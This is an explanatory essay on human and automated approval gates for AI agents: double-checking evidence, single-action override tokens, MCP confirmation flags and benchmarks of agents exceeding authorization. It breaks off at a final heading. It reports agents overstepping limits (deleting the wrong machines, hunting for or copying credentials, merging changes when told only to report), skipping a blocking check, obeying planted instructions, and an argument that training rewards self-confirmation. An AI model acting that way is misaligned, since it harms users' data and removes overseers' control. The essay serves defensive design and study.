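Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, tested whether two crew members catch more mistakes than one. Forty-eight students working alone and 48 pairs each flew four simulated flights. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and to points on a map, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

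On average, participants overlooked 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure, and displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction didn't help. Participants who were taught about the tendency to rely too much on automated aids followed fewer wrong instructions than those given ordinary training (2.59 versus 3.84), but they overlooked just as many events. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reported the same pattern.

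The co-pilot had a limited chance to help, because only the pilot could press the response buttons and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. An approver with no other task might do better, though approvers at work often have other tasks too.

One possible explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person takes less care because someone else is also checking. Skitka cites earlier research in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

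Both members of a pair may also have trusted the same aid. In another of Skitka's experiments, students with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of six events that it failed to announce, while students without one missed 0.18 of them. An approver who sees that an automated reviewer has already passed a command may likewise check it less carefully.

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine, and the evidence for this is also weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often staff followed the rule. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

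*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison in which there were 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

People sometimes miss a mistake even when they check the step that contains it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, a double-check could still have caught 29 errors, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the mistaken step and didn't notice the mistake.

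### Keeping the checks separate

Defenders of double-checking reply that many of these checks weren't independent. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the correct drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says what the answer should be, which makes the second nurse more likely to see what they expect.

Hospital policy required independent checks for 3,563 of the doses observed at a children's hospital in Sydney, but nurses did them for only 36 (1%). They did primed checks for another 3,296 (92.5%). The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without a complete one. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes.

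These results provide little evidence about how well independent checks would work. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, a reply to Koyama and colleagues, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices defends using such checks judiciously. But Sydney's policy already described the independent procedure in detail, so a better policy may not be enough to make checks independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists practical obstacles, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

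A harness can keep the two approvers' checks separate more easily than a busy ward can. It can hide each approver's decision, and the automated reviewer's verdict, until both people have answered. It could also ask the second approver which database the task requires the agent to delete, and only then show which one the agent chose. An approver who wrote "the staging database" would then have a clear reason to refuse a request to delete the production database.

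Both approvers may still depend on the same information. If the harness looks up the wrong volume and labels it "staging", two careful people can make the same mistake. For the most serious actions, the second approver should check the target directly with the service that holds it.

### When a second model counts

Saltzer and Schroeder allow programs to hold the keys, so a model can be one of the two approvers under their principle. The NIST controls and the EU rule both require two people, so a model can't replace either person.

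A model used as a second approver adds protection by catching what the first approver misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that the testers approved (88%), so it would have been an excellent second approver for them. The testers would have added little as a check on the reviewer, because they refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed. A person who backs up a model should know things the model doesn't, such as which customers depend on a table.

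Running the same model twice on the same text is weaker than getting two independent approvals, because whatever misleads the model the first time will probably mislead it again. Claude Code's two-stage reviewer blocks a call only if both stages object, whereas a two-approver rule would block it if either stage objected.

According to Anthropic's March figures, that change would more than halve missed overreach but block at least 20 times as many harmless calls. This tradeoff might be acceptable for a short list of irreversible commands.

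The agent must not control either reviewer. A second model from another company may have different weaknesses, but models trained on similar text can also share blind spots. Giving the second model different evidence is probably more useful than just changing its maker. One reviewer could compare the command with the user's request, while the other examines what the command did in a sandbox, as Wu and colleagues' system does. The first might detect a deletion that nobody asked for, and the second might detect one performed by a harmless-looking script.

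An operator can test whether two models work well as a pair by giving both the same set of harmful actions and counting those that both miss. Their separate miss rates aren't enough, because two models that each miss 10% of the actions could have anywhere from none to all of their misses in common.

### Which actions justify two people

A second human approval often costs more than the first, because the agent has to wait for another busy person. Let *d*₂ be the chance that the second approver catches a harmful action that the first has missed. Using the earlier rule for when a prompt is worth its cost, the second approval saves, on average:

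*p* × *m*₁ × *d*₂ × (1 − *r*) × *L*

As before, *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *r* is the recoverable share. Suppose, with invented values, that *p* is 2% and the first approver misses half of all problems. The second approval costs $63, with $60 for an hour's wait and $3 for the review and occasional wrong refusals.

| Action | Possible loss | Saved if the second approver catches half of what the first missed | Saved if they catch 10% |
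|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a customer table with no copy | $10,000 | $50 | $10 |
| Delete a production database and its backups | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Delete the same database, with a tested copy that recovers 99% of the loss | $1,000,000 | $50 | $10 |

Only deleting the database and its backups justifies a second approver. The possible loss is so large that the second approver is worth having even if they catch just 10% of the mistakes the first one misses.

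A sensible policy lets one person approve deleting data that has a tested copy elsewhere, but requires two people to approve deleting the copy. Two approvals also make sense for large payments to new recipients and the release of confidential records, since nobody can reliably reverse them. They make sense for changes to the approval rules too, because otherwise one person could switch off the requirement and then act alone.

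Two approvals make little sense for routine shell commands, because both people would probably become habituated to the prompts.

In an emergency, such as when an agent detects an intruder, waiting an hour for a second approval could make the damage worse. Two people can instead approve a few reversible responses in advance, such as disconnecting a server without erasing it. One person should always be able to stop an agent, just as either member of an Air Force team can stop the work.

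If the second approver doesn't answer, the harness should keep holding the action. Someone who works alone has no second person to ask, but an automated reviewer can provide a separate check, and a waiting period before permanent deletion can give them a chance to reconsider. They may repeat the original mistake the next day, though by then a broken page or a customer's complaint may have revealed it.

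## Override tokens that fit only one action

However many people approve an action, the harness must be able to identify exactly what they approved. Suppose an agent asks in a chat, "Shall I delete the old volume?", and somebody replies "yes". The reply doesn't identify the volume or establish whether that person may delete it, how long the permission lasts or whether it covers a second deletion. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a security exercise in which an agent twice sought confirmation for a destructive reset. Both times, the person who confirmed it was the one who had requested it, not the owner.

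An approval token is a record that a named approver allowed one specific action, and the harness can check it. Tokens are especially useful for overrides, because an override removes a safeguard, and a vague override can remove it for more actions than the approver intended.

### Dynamic linking

Banks faced the same problem with online payments. A code that proves only that the customer is present could be used to approve a payment of any size to anyone. EU law therefore requires dynamic linking, which ties the code to one payment. Under the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both, so changing either one invalidates it. If a customer approves €40 to a bookshop, the code can't be used to send the bookshop €400 or to send someone else €40.

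The rule leaves the choice of technology open, allowing one-time passwords, digital signatures and similar methods (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). The EU is now updating the payment law behind the rule. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted the new texts on 29 October 2026 and that Parliament still had to vote.

For a batch of payments, the code has to be tied to the total and the list of payees, but not necessarily to the amount each payee gets. An approval for a batch of deletions should be stricter and list every target, because a count of 40 records wouldn't show which records the agent will delete.

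An amount and a payee also describe very little of what an agent does. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, harmful actions succeeded 20% of the time when the request showed only those two facts, compared with 6% when it showed every argument of the call. For example, an extra recipient on an email appeared only in the full request.

### From a tool call to a token

Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up (ASU), which extends dynamic linking to any tool call. *SUDP* (2026) and a Microsoft design use much the same procedure. All three rely on a digest, a short string that a standard function computes from a text. The same text always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same digest.

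Suppose an agent proposes to delete `vol-2c91`, a staging volume. A harness that uses tokens would proceed as follows:

1. It holds the call, looks up the volume and writes the call in a standard form.
2. It computes the digest *h* of that text.
3. It stores the call with an expiry time *t* and a nonce *n*, a random number that works only once. The agent receives just a reference number.
4. It builds the confirmation request from the stored call and shows it to the approver.
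5. If the approver agrees, a device that the agent can't reach, such as the approver's phone, signs *h*, *n* and *t* with a private key. The signature and these three values are the token.
6. When the agent returns with the reference number, the harness checks the signature, the expiry time and whether anything has already used *n*. It then marks *n* as used and runs the stored call.

In symbols:

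*h* = H(standard form of the call)

token = (*h*, *n*, *t*, Sign(*h*, *n*, *t*))

In ASU, a gateway on a separate computer does the harness's part, so the agent can't alter the stored call. The standard form of the deletion might be:

```
{"action":"deleteVolume","environment":"staging","volume":"vol-2c91"}
```

The table shows what happens if the engineer on duty approves this call at 14:02, with expiry at 14:10. The digests are invented and shortened.

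| Call presented with the token | Digest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `vol-2c91` at 14:05 | `5e1c…a4` | The harness runs it |
| Delete `vol-2c91` again at 14:06 | `5e1c…a4` | Refused, because the first call used the nonce |
| Delete `vol-2c91` for the first time at 14:20 | `5e1c…a4` | Refused, because the token has expired |
| Delete `vol-7f3a`, the production volume, at 14:05 | `b907…3d` | Refused, because the digest differs |

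The last case arises only if the agent resubmits the call with a new target. ASU refuses such a call. Otherwise, it runs its stored copy.

The same call can be written in several ways, so the standard form must be defined carefully. ASU converts file paths to full paths and can follow links to the real location. It stores shell commands as lists of arguments and refuses any argument that the tool's definition doesn't include. Microsoft's design writes decimal numbers in Python's format, so a checker written in another programming language would compute a different digest for three of five sample numbers. This mismatch fails closed, because the checker would refuse a valid approval.

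Checking the nonce and marking it as used must be one indivisible step, or two simultaneous retries could both run. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise marks a single-use permission as used in a ledger before the action runs. If the harness crashes between marking the nonce and deleting the volume, the engineer has to approve the deletion again, which is better than risking running an irreversible action twice.

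An override token offers no protection if the agent can act without one. The PocketOS agent found a credential that worked without anyone's approval. In SUDP, a separate program called a custodian holds the credential and performs the approved operation, so the agent never has a credential it could reuse.

### Checking that nothing has changed since the approval

A token can pass all these checks and still be out of date. Suppose a colleague connects `vol-2c91` to the live booking system at 14:04, two minutes after the approval. If the harness doesn't look up the volume again, the stored call and its digest stay the same, so it would delete live data at 14:05. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes the same risk in cloud systems, where another process may change access rules or shut down a machine after the approval.

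*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) uses a file to demonstrate the problem. One session read the file and queued a change for approval. A second session then got approval for a newer version and saved it. When the first session's approval came through, the program confirmed the user, path, type of operation and permissions, and then overwrote the newer version. The researchers ran this only once, so it shows that the flaw exists but not how often it causes damage.

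The remedy is to record the target's version in the request and make the action conditional on it, for example "delete `vol-2c91` only if it is still at version 41". The service that holds the data must compare the versions and delete the volume in one step. If the harness checks the version and then sends an ordinary deletion, somebody can still change the volume in the short gap between the two.

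The harness also has to check that a single approval is both in force and for the current version. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives the example of a support ticket at version 8. Approval 3 is still in force but was for version 7, while approval 4 was for version 8 but has been revoked. A harness that checks separately for an approval in force and an approval for version 8 will find both, even though no valid approval covers the current ticket.

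An exact version check doesn't suit every action. A busy production database changes every few seconds, so an approval tied to its exact contents would lapse before anyone could use it. For a deletion, the harness could instead check the facts the approver relied on, such as which services use the volume and whether a backup exists. An overwrite does need the exact check, because the user would lose any edits made since the approval.

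### Seven properties of a sound approval

Kodathala and colleagues list seven properties that an approval needs to be a real safeguard against the agent.

| Property | What it requires | How ASU provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | Nothing the agent controls can produce, read, alter or reuse the approval | The user approves on a phone, through a separate gateway |
| Effect binding | The action that runs is the one the approver signed | The signature covers the digest of the whole call |
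| Freshness and single use | Each approval expires and causes at most one action | A nonce, an expiry time and a record of used approvals |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code builds the request from the call, and different calls look different | The agent's explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted |
| Non-repudiation | An outsider can verify that the approver's device signed this action | Anyone with the public key can check the signature |
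| Scope integrity | A standing approval covers only what the approver fixed or expressly left open | "Allow similar" can leave an amount open up to a cap, but never the recipient |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't get approval by asking many times | One pending request per session, and a lockout after three refusals |

The researchers used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to prove that each ASU approval is bound to its action and works only once. The proof of binding assumes that the approver decides from the facts rather than the agent's explanation, that the agent can't register its own device as the approver's, and that the approval page is honest. The last assumption is necessary because the phone signs the digest without displaying what it stands for. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found a way for the binding to fail.

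Existing tools have few of these properties. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes (the software on which developers build agents), but not Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could measure, three bound the approval to the action, one did so partly, and four allowed the action to change after approval. They tested seven mechanisms for limits on repeated requests and found none. None of the runtimes produced a signed record that an outsider could verify.

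In five mechanisms, a used approval worked again after someone rolled back the agent's run to an earlier state. A harness should therefore keep its list of used nonces where a rollback doesn't change it.

### What the tests found

Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of trusted rendering by having 15 language models from nine vendors act as approvers. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. The models caught 30% of the harmful requests when they read only the agent's description of the action, and 98% when they read a trusted request, which is built from the call itself. Every model improved with the trusted request. The lowest catch rate with it was 90%, while the highest from the description alone was 52%.

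The trusted request usually included the agent's explanation as well. Leaving the explanation out changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. Perhaps it did little harm because the accompanying facts contradicted it.

When given the trusted request, the models also refused 16% of the harmless actions, compared with none when they read only the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text instead of real message bodies. The models cited the placeholders in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. Real requests could still produce more refusals than that, since every extra detail gives an approver something else to object to.

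No people took part in these experiments. The other tests used simulated approvers with assumed error rates, so they are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often people would make mistakes.

The researchers also compared approval on a phone with the same trusted request on the agent's own machine. The results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the phone version offered "allow similar". The phone added no measurable benefit in these tests, but the agent never controlled the machine's display, which is when a second device should help most. The phone also provides the signature that an outsider can verify.

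*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser agent that also worked well without a second device. The agent reads the real recipient and amount from the form it is about to submit and shows them in the browser's own interface, outside the web page. It then compares the outgoing request with the approved values. Without this safeguard, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time across the models tested. With it, none succeeded. The safeguard blocked no legitimate tasks, and the agent completed 78% of them.

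In a test where the agent tried to extend an approval to a new recipient, the "allow similar" option cut harmful outcomes from 20% to zero when the simulated approver was fairly attentive. It raised them from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

Repeated requests remained a weakness. An agent that kept asking eventually got a harmful action approved in every trial without limits, and in 45% to 60% of trials with ASU's limits. Binding can't prevent this, because each request is accurate and the approver only has to misjudge one. For irreversible actions, a harness could be stricter and refuse further requests about the same target until the user reopens the matter.

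### Overrides already in use

Several kinds of override are available today. Codex lets users overrule its automated reviewer. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed approvals called mandates. Google developed AP2 and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards. Many organizations also have break-glass access, which gives a person wide powers in an emergency and is reviewed later.

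| Override | What it permits | How long it lasts | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | One refused action | One retry | The automated reviewer |
| AP2, user present | One purchase | That purchase | The user |
| AP2, user absent | A purchase within set limits | Until the purchase or the expiry time | The agent, within the limits |
| Break-glass | Whatever the emergency account can do | Until somebody ends the access | The person using it |

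In Codex, the user types `/approve` and picks one of up to ten recent refusals. OpenAI says the approval applies only to that exact action in the same context, and the retry still goes through the reviewer. Codex adds a marker to the reviewer's input to show that the user approved the action. The reviewer can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. The override is as narrow as an ASU token, but the approval is only evidence for the reviewer model's decision, whereas ASU's code checks a signature and runs the call. The second review gives some protection against a user who overrides a refusal without reading it, but it can also block a user who has relevant information the reviewer lacks.

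AP2 applies dynamic linking to the whole purchase. According to *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the checkout contents, and the user's mandate contains a digest of them. If the merchant or the agent changes an item or a price, the mandate no longer matches the checkout. The user signs on a "trusted surface", which must run on ordinary code without a language model.

If the user won't be present, they sign an open mandate that sets limits, such as one pair of running shoes for under €120 by Friday. The agent later chooses the shoes and signs the purchase with its own key, and the merchant checks that the purchase is within the limits. So the user approves a range of purchases without seeing the one the agent makes. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task. It also forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a rejection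 receipt for the previous one.

That rule works only if the agent obeys it, so somebody else has to check for reuse. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, includes this check among the steps for verifying a mandate. Kodathala and colleagues add that a total budget can be enforced only if the company using AP2 keeps a running total of what the agent has spent.

The mandates and receipts can also serve as evidence in a dispute. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects disputes over whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing. It also considers it an open question what counts as valid authorisation when a customer delegates a payment to an agent.

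Break-glass access takes its name from the glass over a fire alarm. In a hospital, it may let a doctor open the record of an unconscious patient whom they don't normally treat. The doctor gives a reason and gets access at once, and the system alerts someone to review the case afterwards. The review deters misuse because the doctor would have to answer for it.

Break-glass access suits an agent poorly, because the prospect of a later review doesn't deter an agent. A named person should therefore hold this access, and it should expire automatically after a short time. It should also exclude irreversible actions where possible, because a review can't restore a deleted backup. Someone dealing with an intruder can use it to disconnect a server or cancel a credential, then request a single-action token if something has to be erased.

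### What a token can't guarantee

A token shows that somebody approved an action, but the approval may be a mistake. If the engineer reads that `vol-2c91` holds the only copy of last month's test results and deletes it anyway, every check passes. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) makes a similar point about signatures and logs, which can't prove in advance that an action is safe, and proposes that some actions carry a mathematical proof that they meet a written condition. A harness could require proof that no production service uses the volume. This would stop some mistaken approvals, but only where somebody had thought of the right condition.

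A token also can't protect against an action that the gate allows without requesting approval. ASU reduces this risk by adding up a user's actions. By default, once the total passes five changes or $200 in ten minutes, the next action needs a new approval, even if an "allow similar" approval would normally cover it.

A token may also not cover everything an approved command runs. The digest of `make clean` covers the command's text but not the Makefile, which somebody could edit after the approval. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) examines this problem and describes related work that binds an approval to everything the approved item depends on, then checks those dependencies again when the item runs. For `make clean`, the digest would have to cover the Makefile and every script it calls.

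That works for files the harness can list beforehand, but not for a script that downloads further instructions as it runs or a code change that starts a deployment on another company's servers. For local commands, the harness can use Wu and colleagues' method and ask for approval after a trial run, when the file changes are known. For remote effects, the service itself has to provide the protection, such as Railway's 48-hour waiting period.

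## When the agent supplies the confirmation itself

An approval token protects the user because the agent can't make one. Many tools accept a much weaker form of confirmation. For example, a tool that deletes files may reject the first call with a message that the caller must set `confirm=true`. The developer probably expected the agent to ask the user before setting the flag, but the model writes the whole tool call and can set the flag without asking.

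Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) state in *When Neither Side Confirms* that a confirmation helps only if the decision comes from outside the model. This design fails that criterion because the model sets the flag itself. The flag might make the model reconsider a careless call, but it can't show that a person agreed.

### Confirmation in MCP servers

Under MCP, the harness can prompt the user before it forwards a call, or the server can send a question for the harness to relay, which MCP calls elicitation. Some harnesses can't relay questions, and the server can't detect whether the harness has already prompted the user. The specification doesn't define what the server should do in that case. It can either run the action anyway (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

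Yao and colleagues read the code of 1,000 projects sampled from MCP's official registry. They sorted the destructive tools, such as those that delete data, send messages or move money, into five tiers.

| Tier | What the server requires before it acts | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | 70% |
| T1 | Nothing, but it labels the tool as destructive | 20% |
| T2 | A confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
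| T3 | The user's answer, unless the harness can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| T4 | The user's answer in every case | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools therefore have no confirmation on the server's side (95% interval 82% to 95%). The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain than their total. Language models did most of the labelling. Two people checked a sample of 60 tools and agreed with the tier for 58, but their judgments imply that about 12% of the tools labelled destructive do something reversible or harmless.

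Servers that ask the user for confirmation often have a fallback that doesn't involve the user. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default ask the user to confirm a destructive action. If the harness can't relay the request, 100 of these tools accept a confirmation flag from the model instead, 30 run without confirmation, and 38 don't run.

Of 41 popular open-source harnesses, 32 have no approval step by default. These are 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 developer kits. Of the other nine applications, seven prompt before ordinary MCP calls, Codex uses the tool's labels to decide whether to prompt, and one uses an automated reviewer. Claude Code and Cursor aren't among the 41 because their code is closed.

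One database server in the registry has a tool for deleting a whole database. The tool prompts the user to confirm, but goes ahead if the harness can't relay the prompt. The coding agent Cline and the chat application LibreChat neither relay such prompts nor require approval before MCP calls by default, so a user who connects the server to either of them has no chance to refuse the deletion.

### What models do with a confirmation flag

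Yao and colleagues also gave agents a harmless task, deleting a note titled "old draft" from a test server. When the server required a flag, the model supplied it in all five harnesses that had no approval step. In 135 of 160 further runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a low-cost model, set the flag on its first call for that note, before the server had refused anything and without asking the user.

The user had requested this deletion, so setting the flag was arguably correct. But the server would have received the same flag if the user had wanted to keep the note. In another test, the list of notes contained planted instructions to delete a second note. Even when those instructions didn't mention the flag, models set it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never tried to delete the second note, but the flag wasn't the reason, since the model set it freely for the first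 one.

### Changing the defaults

To estimate which defaults would help, Yao and colleagues paired each sampled destructive tool with each of the 25 applications and worked out what would happen under different defaults. They made a similar estimate for tools that looked destructive but weren't, to see how many unnecessary prompts each change would cause.

| Default | Destructive pairs that run without approval | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Non-destructive pairs in which the user is asked |
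|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every harness relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every harness prompts unless the tool's label says it is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying questions barely helps because so few servers send any. Prompting by default closes most of the gap, but it more than doubles the share of non-destructive pairs that prompt the user, and users who get used to prompts would be less likely to read the ones that matter. Prompting by default also relies on each server's labels. When Yao and colleagues added destructive tools that their automated search had missed, the share that would run without approval rose from 5.4% to at least 10.6% across all 41 harnesses and kits.

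If every server failed closed on its own, most destructive tools would stop working, sometimes even after the user had approved the call through the harness, because the server has no access to that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that harnesses declare whether they obtain human approval, so that servers need to refuse only when nobody has been asked. That would work if the declaration were accurate, but it doesn't prove that a person approved a particular call.

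These percentages count combinations of software, not users or calls, so a few widely used applications could make the typical user's situation much better or worse than the percentages suggest. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, based on the applications' documentation, the share of destructive pairs without approval fell from 60.7% to 47.5%.

### Approvals given through a person's account

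A gate that requires a named person's approval can have the same weakness if the agent can use that person's account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this at Bashi AI, a London company that makes credit-analysis software. Manji, the company's technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions through one GitHub account. A rule required someone other than the author to approve each change to the main codebase.

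Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes that people or their agents merged had a valid approval. For 71 of them (27%), an agent session had submitted the only valid approval from Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also had markers of an agent's work. GitHub recorded the author and the approver as two different people.

Manji intended this workflow. In some approvals, the agent passed on a decision Manji had already made. Manji left other decisions to the agent and kept no record of which were which. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from the 71 approvals which changes a human had judged.

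The agents' credentials also let them change the rule itself. In late September, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, agents suspended enforcement for individual merges as part of a recorded emergency procedure. Manji treats these as deliberate exceptions, so they aren't evidence that agents defied the rule. But an overreaching agent with the same credentials could have done the same thing without an emergency.

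An earlier incident was clearly overreach. In August, Manji started an agent to do research and explicitly told it to report and take no action. The agent merged two changes anyway, and Manji found out only from a routine query. Most of the team's later corrections to its agents were also only written instructions. Of 45 standing rules written over two and a half weeks, 35 had no mechanism to enforce them.

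### What AI developers have recorded

Anthropic and OpenAI have published cases in which an agent treated its own judgment as enough authority to act. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent whose login failed partway through a task began searching settings and configuration files for other credentials. In another, a check blocked a deployment, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. The second case more closely resembles setting a confirmation flag, because the option was meant for someone who had decided that skipping the check was safe.

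OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes similar behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model. A user authorized the deletion of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. In another case, a user asked the agent to keep a data-processing job running. When the job couldn't read its files, the agent found stored credentials on one machine and copied them to another without the user's authorization.

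OpenAI compared Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, by having both continue earlier coding sessions from the same points. Sol more often did things a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI says the absolute rates remained low. It says misaligned behaviour in coding comes mainly from the model being eager to finish and treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It hadn't observed Sol doing such things as part of a broader plan against the user.

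After GPT-5.6's release, The Decoder reported that the model had deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it ran with full access and no sandbox. OpenAI said the model had mishandled a setting that points to the user's home folder, and called this "an honest mistake". A clear confirmation request from outside the model could also catch such errors.

### How often agents exceed their authorization

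Incident reports don't show how often agents exceed their instructions, so researchers have built tasks to test whether they do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks expanded from 44 documented cases. In one, a user asks the agent to diagnose a software error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

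Zhang and colleagues ran four models in three harnesses, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, harness and effort. The overall rate was nearly the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to misbehave more often than planted instructions did (23.5% compared with 17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. Asking may have helped, but the agents chose when to ask, so the runs in which they asked could have differed in other ways.

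Long tasks give agents more opportunities to exceed their authorization. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks and found that the most capable ones exceeded their authorization in 43% to 61% of runs. The weaker models did so less often, partly because they got less done. In 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the work without exceeding its authorization, so the violations were usually avoidable.

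Those rates are weak evidence about irreversible harm. The most common violation was collecting more data than the task needed, and some of the limits came from professional norms that the user hadn't stated. Cao and colleagues also kept only tasks in which agents had taken the tempting shortcut during trial runs, and they describe the benchmark as a stress test. When people audited 20 of the tasks, they judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them.

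A limit can also disappear when one agent delegates to another. In Xu, Zhang and colleagues' *MASDRIFT* (2026), users ask for preparatory work but reserve the final step for themselves. For example, an agent may prepare a batch of payments but not issue them. Nearly all the reserved actions are irreversible.

| Arrangement | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action |
|---|---|
| One agent | At most 1% |
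| Agents working as equals | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| One level of supervising agents | 2.7% |
| Three levels of supervising agents | 19.8% |

At each handover, the restriction was more likely to be lost than the goal. An agent at the bottom could receive "pay the suppliers" without "after I approve" and see nothing wrong with paying. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handovers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effects of those other differences.

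### How training could teach an agent to confirm for itself

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high score. If the score depends on finishing the task and the agent can supply the confirmation itself, training will favour doing so.

Suppose an agent must delete an old table with a tool that requires `confirm=true`. In this invented example, the agent scores 1 if the table is gone at the end and 0 otherwise. If it asks for approval, a simulated user approves 90% of the time, and the wait lowers the score by 0.05.

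| What the agent does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asks, and sets the flag only if the user approves | 0.90 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.85 |
| Sets the flag without asking | 1.00 |

If the agent initially sets the flag without asking the user in 20% of attempts, its average score is 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.88. Attempts where it doesn't ask score 0.12 above that average, and attempts where it does ask score 0.03 below it. Training therefore makes the agent set the flag without asking more often, until it hardly ever asks. This can happen even if the agent doesn't want to deceive anyone or represent the flag as a user's consent.

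More generally, let *R* be the reward for finishing, *q* the chance that the user approves and *k* the cost of asking:

score for asking = *q* × *R* − *k*

score for self-confirming = *R*

Self-confirming wins whenever the user sometimes refuses or asking costs anything at all. A penalty *P* can reverse this, but graders catch self-confirmation only some of the time. If they catch it with chance *s*, the penalty works only if:

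*s* × *P* > (1 − *q*) × *R* + *k*

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.15, so if graders catch 5% of cases, the penalty has to be more than three times the reward for finishing.

If the decision is made outside the model, and the harness runs the tool only after receiving a real approval, setting the flag alone scores 0 and asking scores 0.85. The agent still scores more when the approver says yes, so it could learn to describe its actions too favourably. In explaining why Codex has a separate reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that optimizing an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome".

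Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied an older version of this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and brings it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to protect it. A robot that could disable the switch might learn to do that instead.

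Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, update their estimate of an action's value towards these targets:

Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × (value of the next action actually taken)

Here *r* is the immediate reward and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. When a person interrupts the agent, Sarsa uses the forced action in its update and lowers its estimate of whatever led to it. Q-learning uses the best action the agent could have taken, so the interruption doesn't distort its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense if the agent still explores enough, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

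Their result doesn't apply to a confirmation flag that the agent sets itself, because an interruption comes from outside the agent's choices. Setting the flag is one of the agent's own actions, and Q-learning would correctly learn that it increases reward. The scoring in the table example also lacks Q-learning's correction, because a refusal lowers the score of the whole attempt, including the decision to ask.

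### What the recorded cases show

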